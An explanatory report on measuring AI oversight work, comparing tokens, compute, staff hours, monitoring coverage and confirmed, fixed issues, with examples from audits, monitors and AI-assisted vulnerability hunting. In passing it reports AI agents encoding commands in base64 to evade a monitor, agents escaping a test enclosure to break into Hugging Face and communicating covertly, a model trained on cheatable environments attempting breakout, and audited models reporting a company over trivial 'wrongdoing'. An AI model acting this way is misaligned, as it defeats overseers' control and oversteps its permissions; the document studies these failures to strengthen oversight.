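# How to measure AI oversight work: tokens spent, findings counted, or issues confirmed and fixed

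## What oversight programs produce and what can be counted

An oversight program is organized work to find and correct bad behavior or flaws in AI systems. AI developers run such programs on their own models, and government institutes and outside firms run them too. Programs can report their effort, output or outcomes. Effort measures count what goes in, such as tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write, and that developers bill for), computing power, staff hours or records read. Output measures count what the program produces, such as the problems it has flagged. Outcome measures give the number or rate of verified results, such as problems that somebody independent confirmed and engineers then repaired. The choice matters because different measures can rank the same two programs in opposite order.

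### Red-teaming, audits and monitors

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens conversations with classifiers, programs meant to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bug bounty, a standing offer of rewards to outsiders who can get past those safeguards. A finding in this program is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a dangerous question answered.

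In an automated audit, AI agents do most of the searching for problems. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools. Anthropic released one such auditing tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to look for. An auditor model then invents a scenario, simulates the users and tools, and talks to the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript, and people read the worst ones. In one set of scenarios, the researchers cast models as agents inside fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in candy. This is also an informative finding, because it suggests that the models were responding to a familiar kind of story more than to any harm.

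A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads records of an AI agent's real work, rather than the staged situations used in an audit, and flags what looks wrong. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs one over the coding agents its staff use, and has caught agents encoding their commands in base64, which makes text unreadable at a glance, to get around monitoring. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system read tens of millions of records in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from red-teaming by staff, and none at the highest level. The number of records read measures effort and the number of alerts measures output, but neither measures how often agents misbehaved. Monitoring coverage, the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor reads, also measures effort.

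Much of the best public data comes from related work in which AI agents search ordinary software for security flaws. The people who maintain that software often publish their verdicts on the reported flaws, which makes it unusually easy to see how many findings are never confirmed or fixed. Evidence about software applies only in part to AI systems, so it matters which of the two a number describes.

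### From effort to harm avoided

The steps run as follows, and something drops out at each arrow:

effort → candidate findings → distinct findings → confirmed issues → fixed issues → harm avoided

A candidate finding is a reported problem that nobody has yet checked. Most effort produces no candidate findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines a campaign in which Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model a thousand times to look for software flaws and got "several dozen" findings. Nobody could have known which runs would succeed, so the failed runs are part of the work it took to get those findings.

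Distinct findings are those left after someone merges the duplicates. AI seems to make duplication worse. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes repeat reports from people who run the same tools on the same code. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a file-transfer program with many billions of installations, and receives many such reports.

A confirmed issue is a distinct problem that someone other than its finder has reproduced or accepted as real. When Anthropic used an earlier model to search the Firefox browser, it submitted 112 unique reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, by Pesoli and colleagues' count. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers agreed with five, classed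 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The service was right 11% of the time if it promised vulnerabilities, or 91% if it promised only defects. The maintainers had also raised their bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the same 45 reports would probably have scored better a year earlier. The reliability of a count of confirmed issues is therefore limited by the standard of whoever confirms them.

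A fixed issue is a confirmed issue that a later test shows is gone from the system in use. When Stenberg wrote, eleven of the bugs from that email had not yet been repaired.

The same losses occur in oversight of AI systems. Language models learn partly by practicing on simulated tasks, called training environments, and a badly built one can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review that flagged such environments and left a human to rule on each flag. By the spring of 2026, defects were arriving faster than the company could filter or repair them. It froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated them only after repair. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they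 should have been. Unlike the removal of a duplicate or mistaken report, these dismissals left real problems unaddressed.

Oversight is meant to prevent harm, but almost nobody can observe the harm it prevents, because that would require a comparison with a world in which the repair never happened. A lack of visible harm after a repair is weak evidence that the repair prevented any, since most unrepaired flaws cause no visible harm either. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count by the security firm VulnCheck in which only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 had confirmed exploitation by the end of that year. Harm can also occur even when a repair works, because an attacker may get in another way, such as with a stolen password.

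Occasionally, a developer can roughly test what would have happened without oversight. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its reviews had identified as open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test enclosure and attack outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is decent evidence that removing such environments prevents some misbehavior, but it comes from simulations, and Anthropic says only that it suspects its quality control prevented worse incidents. Most programs can count the issues they fixed but not what those fixes prevented.

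### Two invented programs

The figures below are invented. They describe two oversight programs working on comparable systems.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tokens | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Candidate findings | 1,000 | 150 |
| Distinct findings | 400 | 120 |
| Confirmed issues | 100 | 90 |
| Fixed issues | 20 | 60 |

Program A used more tokens than Program B and produced more findings, with or without duplicates, and more confirmed issues. Program B had three times as many fixed issues. A's lead shrinks further down the table. It has nearly seven times as many candidate findings as B, a little over three times as many distinct findings, and only a tenth more confirmed issues.

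A's manager could fairly reply that repair is often someone else's job, and that A found ten more real problems than B, which a better-staffed engineering team could still fix. The table also treats all issues as equal, and B's 60 might be trivial. Both points are good reasons to ask for more than one number. Still, by the day of the count, B's work had removed 60 problems from a system in use, and A's had removed 20.

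Three rates help in reading such a table. The confirmation rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of checked candidate findings that prove real. If both programs checked every distinct finding, this rate is 25% for A and 75% for B. The fix rate, or remediation coverage, is the share of confirmed issues that were fixed, which is 20% for A and 67% for B. The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the problems present that the program finds. It can't be calculated from the table because nobody knows how many problems there were.

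The usual way to measure the detection rate is a seeded test, in which someone plants known problems and counts how many the program catches. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 AI models on which researchers can run such tests of auditing tools. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors.

### Why the choice of unit has become pressing

When a person had to work for hours or weeks to produce one candidate finding, the number of findings roughly indicated how much care had gone into the work. With AI agents, it no longer does. Stenberg quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, just reading them would cost $128,000. The half hour is the assumption of a vendor with products to sell, but Stenberg's own experience is worse,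 at hours to days per report.

The main problem has shifted from bad reports to the work of assessing well-made ones. The curl project ended its bug bounty in early 2026 because it was receiving so many reports of invented vulnerabilities. The reports that followed were mostly competent, but Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that good writing used to be a sign of careful analysis, but reviewers now have to work out whether a well-made report describes anything real. They also have to check the supporting evidence. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that maintainers reject about 24% of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or steps meant to trigger the reported bug) and about 5% of other reproducers.

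It is less clear which step causes the backlog. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the people who validate, review and release repairs are now the scarce resource, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) likewise names verifying, disclosing and patching as the new limits on progress. Stenberg would emphasize checking, because a confirmed flaw in curl is usually quick to fix. In either case, progress depends on how many skilled people are available, which a count of candidate findings doesn't measure.

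Findings about AI systems, like those about software, are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a comparison between an automated red-teaming system and the company's bug bounties for its biological-weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

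Checking has no comparable speed-up on record, and *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* explains why that would weaken oversight. It argues that people could understand almost any single action by a near-future AI system given enough time, but they don't have time to do this for every action. In practice, an oversight program can give each action only a limited amount of human attention, and it misses anything too subtle to catch within that limit.

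### What the measure is for

People use these numbers for at least four purposes: managing a team, comparing suppliers, deciding on a release and assuring the public. A unit that is useful for one purpose can be misleading for another.

Someone managing an oversight team needs numbers that change within days or weeks, and counts taken before issues are confirmed and fixed may be enough. Anthropic ran an extra check on a sample of its training data to find conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and the company stopped running it routinely. The number of distinct findings that no other check makes is a sensible measure for that decision. But a count of zero could mean either that there was nothing else to find or that the new check missed the same problems as the old ones, and only something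 like a seeded test could distinguish the two.

Comparing suppliers requires common definitions, especially of what counts as a confirmed issue. A supplier that delivers a thousand unchecked reports leaves most of the work to its customer. For open-source software, Pesoli and colleagues therefore favor counting accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, a measure on which such a supplier would score poorly.

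For a decision on whether to release a system, the issues that remain matter more than those already dealt with, so the 60 fixes in Program B's favor matter little. Program A left 80 confirmed issues open and Program B left 30, and neither figure includes issues the programs missed. Whoever approves the release needs to know the open issues, their severity, and some estimate of the detection rate.

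Members of the public cannot inspect anything themselves, so it matters a good deal to them who did the counting. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. This count of findings is good evidence of what the model can do, but how much safer the software has become depends on how many of those flaws were repaired. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public other numbers, including measures of how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and a plan to let outside evaluators monitor those numbers from inside the company. Anthropic also handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, because it wanted outsiders to see the tool's results as neutral.

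Any of these uses can turn a measure into a target, and a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to track (Goodhart's law). A red team paid per candidate finding will deliver candidate findings, whether or not the system gets safer.

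## Measuring effort: tokens, compute, hours and monitoring coverage

An oversight program can measure its effort on the day it does the work, while confirming and fixing a problem may take months. Token and compute figures are also hard to fake, because whoever sells the tokens or runs the chips keeps a separate record. Measuring effort also gives credit to an auditor who carefully searches a sound system and finds no problems, which is useful work that a count of findings would score as zero.

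Effort figures can also show where a monitor can't have found anything, such as in the nine tenths of an agent's records that it didn't read. But no effort measure shows how well the monitor searched, and different units can give very different estimates of how much it searched.

### Tokens

A monitor built on a language model costs money for every token it reads and every token it writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of checking one record of an agent's work, which in simplified form is:

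cost per record = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × tokens written × number of samples)

The last term accounts for monitors that score the same point several times and average the scores. Some of the benchmark's monitors scored each point five times. Prices differ about tenfold between cheap and expensive models, so two programs that use the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts.

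The number of tokens read depends heavily on how the monitor works. Suppose a record has 100 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once, separately, reads 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record so far with each new message reads about 2.5 million. Both cover the whole record. The rereading monitor might detect a plan spread over many messages that the other would miss, but it isn't necessarily fifty times as effective. The benchmark cites earlier work in which monitors that go through a record in sequence still performed well when they ran on cheap models.

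Measured effort also depends on whether a program counts model calls or tokens. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured the effect of adding planning and verification steps to an AI agent, with a verifier that blocks unsafe actions and sends them back for revision. The added steps multiplied model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. Tokens rose more because the planning and checking messages made each call longer. In some runs, the agent went through many rounds of blocking and revision. For one model, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens took at least 355,000 each. Reporting only total tokens would count these repeated rounds as extra diligence, so a program should also report the median per run.

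Token counts are also a poor guide to risk. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) treats an agent's resource use, monetary cost and risk as three independent quantities. For example, deleting data takes few tokens but can do great harm. An oversight program that allocates review in proportion to tokens will therefore concentrate on long runs, which may not be the risky ones.

One public figure for token spending comes from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of their hacking skills escaped their enclosure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) recounts that roughly 700 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them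 apart. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the agents' behavior used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a developer's models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. Both facts matter when deciding how far to trust the inquiry, but the dollar figure doesn't show them.

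A token count doesn't show what the tokens were used for. In March 2026, thieves stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that give access to an account, and used $600,000 worth of credits. Nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). The thieves used more tokens than the Hugging Face inquiry, so a measure of oversight based only on tokens would count the theft as the larger effort.

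### Hours and human reviews

Staff time is the total number of hours people worked, and by this measure the Hugging Face inquiry was small. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days on site at OpenAI. If all three were there throughout, they worked 18 days in total, with about $22,000 in credits per person per day. Presumably the agents had produced far more text than three people could read in a week, so models did most of the reading. Comparing audits by staff time alone would miss nearly all of that work.

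Hours are still worth counting, because skilled people are scarce and their judgment decides what happens to a finding. But a person can spend those hours without paying attention. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and warns that people who approve so many stop looking closely at what they approve.

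In a later trial with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from the software vendor Unless, relays these results, which Anthropic announced when it made automatic checks the default in place of these requests. Paid testers may click through requests faster than engineers guarding their own systems, so the human figure could be too low for careful workplaces. Even so, a log from such a product would show a human decision before every command, although most of the dangerous ones would have gone through.

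A program that counts human reviews should also report how long they took and how often the reviewer overruled the machine. If reviewers spend four seconds on each case and never disagree with the machine, the number of reviews is little evidence that they scrutinized the cases.

### Shares of compute

Compute is usually measured as the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Chips differ in power, so adding up hours across different chips requires a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Developers tend to publish the result as a percentage, which keeps the absolute amount private but means the figure depends on which total they divide by.

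In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covered. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not pass this cost on to customers. Because the 20% applies only to monitored work, the overall increase depends on how much work is monitored. The system would add 2% to OpenAI's total computing if it covered a tenth of it, and 10% if it covered half.

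The 20% figure helps other developers budget for similar monitoring, and it shows that OpenAI was willing to commit substantial resources. As a measure of safety, however, it can move in the wrong direction. It would fall if OpenAI's engineers found a more efficient monitor that caught just as much, and rise if they made the present one less efficient.

Anthropic's figures, published in September 2026, cover both compute and the supervision of its agents. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary for PyTorch users, lists each figure with what outsiders would need to verify it.

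| Measure | Figure | Period | Needed for outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of compute for AI R&D | 6% | July 13–20, 2026 | Published definitions of the categories, and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample |
| Safety research as a share of AI-led AI R&D | 12% | July 13–20, 2026 | As above |
| Agent actions that pass through a monitor | 100% | August 2026 | The monitor's detection rate for known misbehavior, and independent red-teaming |
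| Actions blocked | 0.002% | August 2026 | As above |
| Human reviews | About 50 a week | August 2026 | As above |

The 6% is a rough figure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that it relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and one large training run could make a week unusual. The figure is a share of research compute only, so it excludes the chips that serve customers.

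The 12% applies to research led by Claude, which made up 26% of the company's AI R&D work by August. If both percentages count compute in the same way, the share of research led by AI is about twice as high in safety as in research overall. A growing part of the safety effort would then also need oversight.

The share of compute that a company reports spending on safety depends on what it counts as safety and which total it divides by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that spends 64% of its compute on research that makes AI more capable and 4% on other research. Another 4% runs classifiers that check for misuse, 7% sits idle, and the rest serves customers. If all the other research is safety research, the company could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its compute, 6% of its research compute, or 8% of its compute including the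 classifiers.

The measured share depends as much on how research is classified as on the denominator. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Much work does both, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also easier to sell. Under that rule, Anthropic's share would probably be below 6%.

Safety research also differs from oversight. The 6% may include a study of how neural networks represent ideas, even if it finds no problems in a current model, and may exclude the monitors that read agents' actions every day. To find out how much compute a developer spends on oversight, readers would need a separate figure for monitoring and auditing.

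There is also no agreed target for safety's share of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models how a regulator would want a developer to divide its chips. In that model, the best ratio of safety compute to compute for running models falls under some conditions when AI progress is very fast. A falling share is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a developer is neglecting safety.

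### Monitoring coverage

Monitoring coverage is the number of actions that a monitor read, divided by the number of actions that agents took. Anthropic's 100% coverage took considerable work, since about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on its most-used internal platform alone. But agents that run without logs are missing from both counts, so a company can have 100% coverage of only the systems it knows about. Coverage also counts an action as read whether the monitor saw only the agent's commands or its reasoning as well.

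What coverage does is set a ceiling. If problems are spread evenly over everything the agents do, then:

detection rate = coverage × share of problems caught in what the monitor reads

A monitor that reads less than half of all activity can catch several times as many problems as one that reads everything. Suppose one monitor reads everything and catches 10% of the problems, while another reads only the riskiest 40% of activity and catches 70% of the problems there. If problems are spread evenly across all activity, the second monitor catches 28% of the total. If the riskiest 40% contains 90% of the problems, it catches 63%.

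In the extreme case, a program that marks every action as safe without examining it scores 100% for coverage. It also works instantly, costs almost nothing and needs no human reviewer time. Token spending and staff hours would show how little the program does, but a developer that published only the coverage figure would appear to have its agents fully supervised.

Anthropic's monitor blocks about 20 actions in every million, or 0.002%. That rate could mean that it stops nearly all misbehavior by mostly well-behaved agents, or that it misses most misbehavior. Distinguishing between these would require a seeded test, which is why Park's list of what outsiders would need includes the detection rate.

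The 50 human reviews a week are hard to judge for the same reason. At half an hour each, they would take one person about three days. That could be plenty if the monitor sends reviewers the 50 cases that most need a person, but doubling the number of reviews won't help much if it sends the wrong cases.

Anthropic also tracks review latency, the delay before an action is reviewed. A check counts equally toward coverage whether it happens before the action or the next morning, but only the earlier check can stop an agent from deleting a database. Late review can still help, for example in finding a pattern of misbehavior or removing a bad training environment. A program's coverage figures would be more useful if they separated actions checked before they take effect from actions checked afterwards, and gave the typical delay for the latter.

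A developer could report 100% monitoring coverage every year through 2030 and still catch less misbehavior each year, because models can become harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release and tracks the properties that allow a monitor to catch them misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

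### Letting outsiders check the figures

Compute is easier to verify than the other units. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* already estimates from outside how much computing capacity five leading developers use. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing how a company divides that capacity between safety and everything else. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, developers don't yet keep the accounts that an audit would need.

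Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports. The main purpose is to make it possible to slow the development of more capable AI and prove that the slowdown is real. The same records would also give the public audited figures for safety research and monitoring. Dean and Larsen set out how the process could work:

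1. The company logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used and who ran it. Research jobs carry their code and datasets. Monitoring jobs carry a pointer to the workloads they monitor.
2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and people then sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
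3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The pointers in the monitoring logs would be especially useful for judging oversight, because an auditor could use them to work out which workloads had a monitor instead of accepting the company's own coverage figure. The random sample of projects is also a sensible check, since readers with some expertise could see whether a "safety" project looks like one.

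Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed split, for instance by reclassifying a sample of workloads, and making sure that the company has no compute hidden elsewhere. Classifying workloads requires people who understand AI research, while finding hidden compute mostly requires expertise in hardware and networks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with undeclared work on a known cluster of chips, where the operator has to prove to the auditor that the cluster ran only the declared workloads. Proposals include tamper-proof enclosures around the chips and devices that keep a binding record of traffic in and out of the cluster. Such a proof would not establish whether the operator had described the declared workloads honestly. A company could declare a capabilities experiment as safety research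 and pass, unless somebody also read the code.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They estimate that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even against such a company. If that means 6% of the company's compute, auditors could confirm a deep cut in capabilities research, such as the fall from 66% to 20% in one of their illustrations, but not that safety research gets 4% or 6%, because the error could be as large as the share being measured. Auditors could still examine the safety workloads directly, since the company has every reason to point them out, and judge whether each one is safety research.

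Access is another limit. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators would give them roughly the access that its own risk teams have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows what the public might get from such an arrangement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But the assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore had an independent expert's word for the conclusions, which is worth more than the company's own, but could not check most of the reasoning.

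### Minimum effort

A rule could require developers to put in a minimum amount of effort as well as report it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give evaluation teams adequate time, staff and computing power. What counts as adequate is a matter of judgment, and a developer in a hurry to release a model is likely to accept too little. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, since an inspector could check it against timesheets or metered computing use, and it would expose a company that does almost no testing.

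Choosing the number and unit for a minimum is difficult. The Hugging Face inquiry would have fallen short of a minimum of 20 working days if its three investigators spent only their six days on it, but it would have met a minimum of $100,000 in tokens four times over. Either threshold would need revising as models became cheaper and better. Later searching also usually finds less than earlier searching, so a program that has reached the minimum may gain little from continuing the same search, or may have spent all its effort looking in the wrong place.

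Stan reports that in August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill that requires the state, by January 2028, to certify independent organizations able to test frontier models. A certified organization could set the hours and tokens to suit each case, though it would need protection from clients who prefer a short inspection.

A minimum is easier to justify for monitoring coverage than for tokens or hours, because coverage below 100% leaves a definite set of actions that no monitor reads. A regulator can ask the developer which actions those are and why it left them out.

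## Turning candidate findings into confirmed issues

In mid-2025, only about 5% of the bug reports sent to the curl project were legitimate, according to slides from GitHub, which hosts open-source code. AI tools have since become much better at finding flaws. But Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that working out which findings are real is still the bottleneck.

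Checking candidate findings takes five steps: defining what counts as one issue, merging duplicates, reproducing the problem, rating its severity, and having someone other than the finder decide whether to confirm it. Merging comes early because comparing two reports takes less work than reproducing the same problem twice.

### Defining one issue

Two tests usually settle whether findings are one issue or several. Tu, Wang and colleagues built both into BenchGuard (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026), a tool that uses language models to look for errors in benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing AI agents. Under the one-fix test, two findings are the same issue if repairing one would make the other disappear. Under the split test, one finding is two issues if someone could repair one part and leave the other. Experts had revised 17 tasks in one benchmark, and the split test divided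 those revisions into 24 issues, so the total for the same work depends on whether one counts tasks or issues.

Both tests are harder to apply to an AI model's behavior. One round of retraining might remove several unrelated bad behaviors, or it might block one wording of a jailbreak and leave many others working, and nobody knows which until they try it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a red-teaming method can get a high raw count by finding many variants of one jailbreak. The paper's system has to find attacks that differ from each other and cover six categories of threat.

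A practical definition of an issue in a model specifies the behavior, the situation that triggers it and the model version. Forty differently worded prompts that use the same trick to get a forbidden answer would then count as one issue. It's best to write the definition before the search starts, because afterwards everyone can see which definition gives the larger total, and that could bias their choice.

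### Merging duplicates

A language model can compare reports using little compute. BenchGuard has its auditor model merge its own duplicates before reporting, but this doesn't catch duplicates between models. When Tu and colleagues sorted the leftover findings from five models, 24 that pointed to serious contradictions described only five distinct problems.

Missing a duplicate inflates the count, but wrongly merging two reports is worse because engineers repair one problem and close the report on another. People who know the system make fewer wrong merges, but their time is expensive. The most reliable check is to rerun the reproduction steps from every merged report after a repair and reopen any report whose steps still trigger a problem. The count of distinct issues is therefore provisional until there is a repair to test.

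An outside finder can't complete this step alone, because only the system's owner sees what everyone else has reported. The finder's own count of distinct findings is therefore an upper limit, since some may duplicate other people's reports.

### Reproducing the problem

The strongest evidence of a software flaw is a test that triggers it. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Cen Zhang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted search by Microsoft researchers that produced eight working exploits, each giving an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. A working exploit leaves little doubt that the flaw is real. It can take a long time to write, but it takes almost no effort to rerun. A weaker test may crash a program with an input that no real user could supply.

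The person reproducing a finding also needs to know how the AI agent came to report it. The Eclipse Foundation argues that the agent's prompt is part of the evidence because it shows whether somebody asked for exploitable flaws or for anything that sounded alarming. For a finding about a model's behavior, the equivalent record would include the full transcript, the instructions, the model version and the settings.

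Behavior is harder to reproduce than a software flaw because language models choose their words partly at random. A model may misbehave in one run and behave well in the next nine. If a behavior appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n new runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behavior that appears in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of showing up at least once in ten runs. For a behavior that appears in 2% of runs, that chance is only 18%, and it takes about 150 runs to reach 95%. Ten clean reruns are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a rare behavior, which may still matter a great deal in a model with millions of users.

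Recording how often the behavior appeared, such as in 3 of 100 runs, is better than recording only "reproduced" or "not reproduced." The count should exclude the original run, because the auditor picked it for looking bad.

If a monitor catches an agent deleting a company's database, by contrast, the logs can confirm the deletion without anyone reproducing it. Reruns are needed only to show that the agent tends to do this.

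### Rating severity

A finding can be real and still not matter much. In July, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) wrote that the bugs in AI-generated reports are now real, but most are not practical vulnerabilities that an attacker would use. A program that counts all real bugs equally would reward finders for reporting bugs of little practical importance.

BenchGuard defines four severity levels. A critical error makes a task impossible, a high one causes the benchmark to grade valid answers wrongly, a medium one affects some valid approaches, and a low one is a minor or unusual case. If the auditor model can't show that an error would change anybody's score, it has to report a warning instead of a bug. This rule is worth copying because it requires whoever reports a bug to show that it does harm.

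AI models are worse at rating the severity of flaws than at finding them. Stenberg finds that they still have trouble judging the security context, such as whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code. They also tend to give users what they ask for. CyberScoop describes how this produces reports full of speculation about whether a flaw is exploitable, and how each report takes human attention and tokens to dismiss.

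The system's owner knows the context best but may have reasons to choose a low severity rating, especially just before a release. An outside expert has less reason to be lenient but knows less about how people use the system. An exploit proves that an attack is possible without showing how many users are exposed to it. One reasonable arrangement is for a model to propose a rating, the owner to set it, and a second person to approve any downgrade from the top two levels.

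### Choosing who decides

The last step makes a candidate finding into a confirmed issue or rejects it. Each option has its own costs and mistakes.

| Who or what decides | Cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent human expert | Scarce skilled time | Misreads deliberate choices as errors, or the reverse |
| The system's owner | Half an hour to several days per report | Rejects real problems to save work or protect a release, or changes the standard over time |
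| A second AI model | Usually cents | Shares the finder's blind spots, or misses the context |
| An executable test | Expensive to write, nearly free to rerun | Covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test |

A second AI model is most useful as a filter before people get involved. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, 2026) describes how the internet company Cloudflare reduces false alarms with adversarial review, in which one part of the system challenges what another has found. In a discussion on LWN, a Linux news site, a developer describes running each analysis three times. The first two passes run independently, and the third uses the results of both. Agreement between the first two is stronger evidence than agreement with the third, which may simply repeat the earlier results.

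A model's confidence in a finding does not confirm it. BenchGuard labels a finding "Confirmed" if the auditor model puts the probability that it is real at 0.8 or more, but Tu and colleagues warn that these labels are not calibrated and that experts still have to rule on the findings. They hold their own results to a stricter standard, counting 12 errors in the ScienceAgentBench benchmark because its creators accepted all 12. In another benchmark, ProgramBench, the tool produced 114 likely findings, but the maintainers had confirmed only some of them, so they call those results preliminary.

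An owner can also accept a finding in more than one way. Of the 59 reports that Microsoft's researchers sent to the Linux kernel's developers, 38 (64%) led to merged fixes and 33 (56%) received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Either number could still rise after the results were published. The people running a program should choose which form of acceptance to count before they see the totals.

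### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published results from a pilot that put findings through most of these steps. It concerned ordinary software, not AI behavior. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that AI scans of six open-source projects produced thousands of raw findings, which checking cut down to 99 private reports. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the stages:

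1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the projects, which included the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific repair. This took about two days per project.
4. The team sent private reports to the maintainers. By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of the repairs had reached an official release.

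The pilot took its code name from MDASH, Microsoft's scanning system. According to InfoQ (2026), MDASH uses separate agents to scan code, debate findings, validate them, merge duplicates and attempt exploits. People still had to do a lot of checking afterward.

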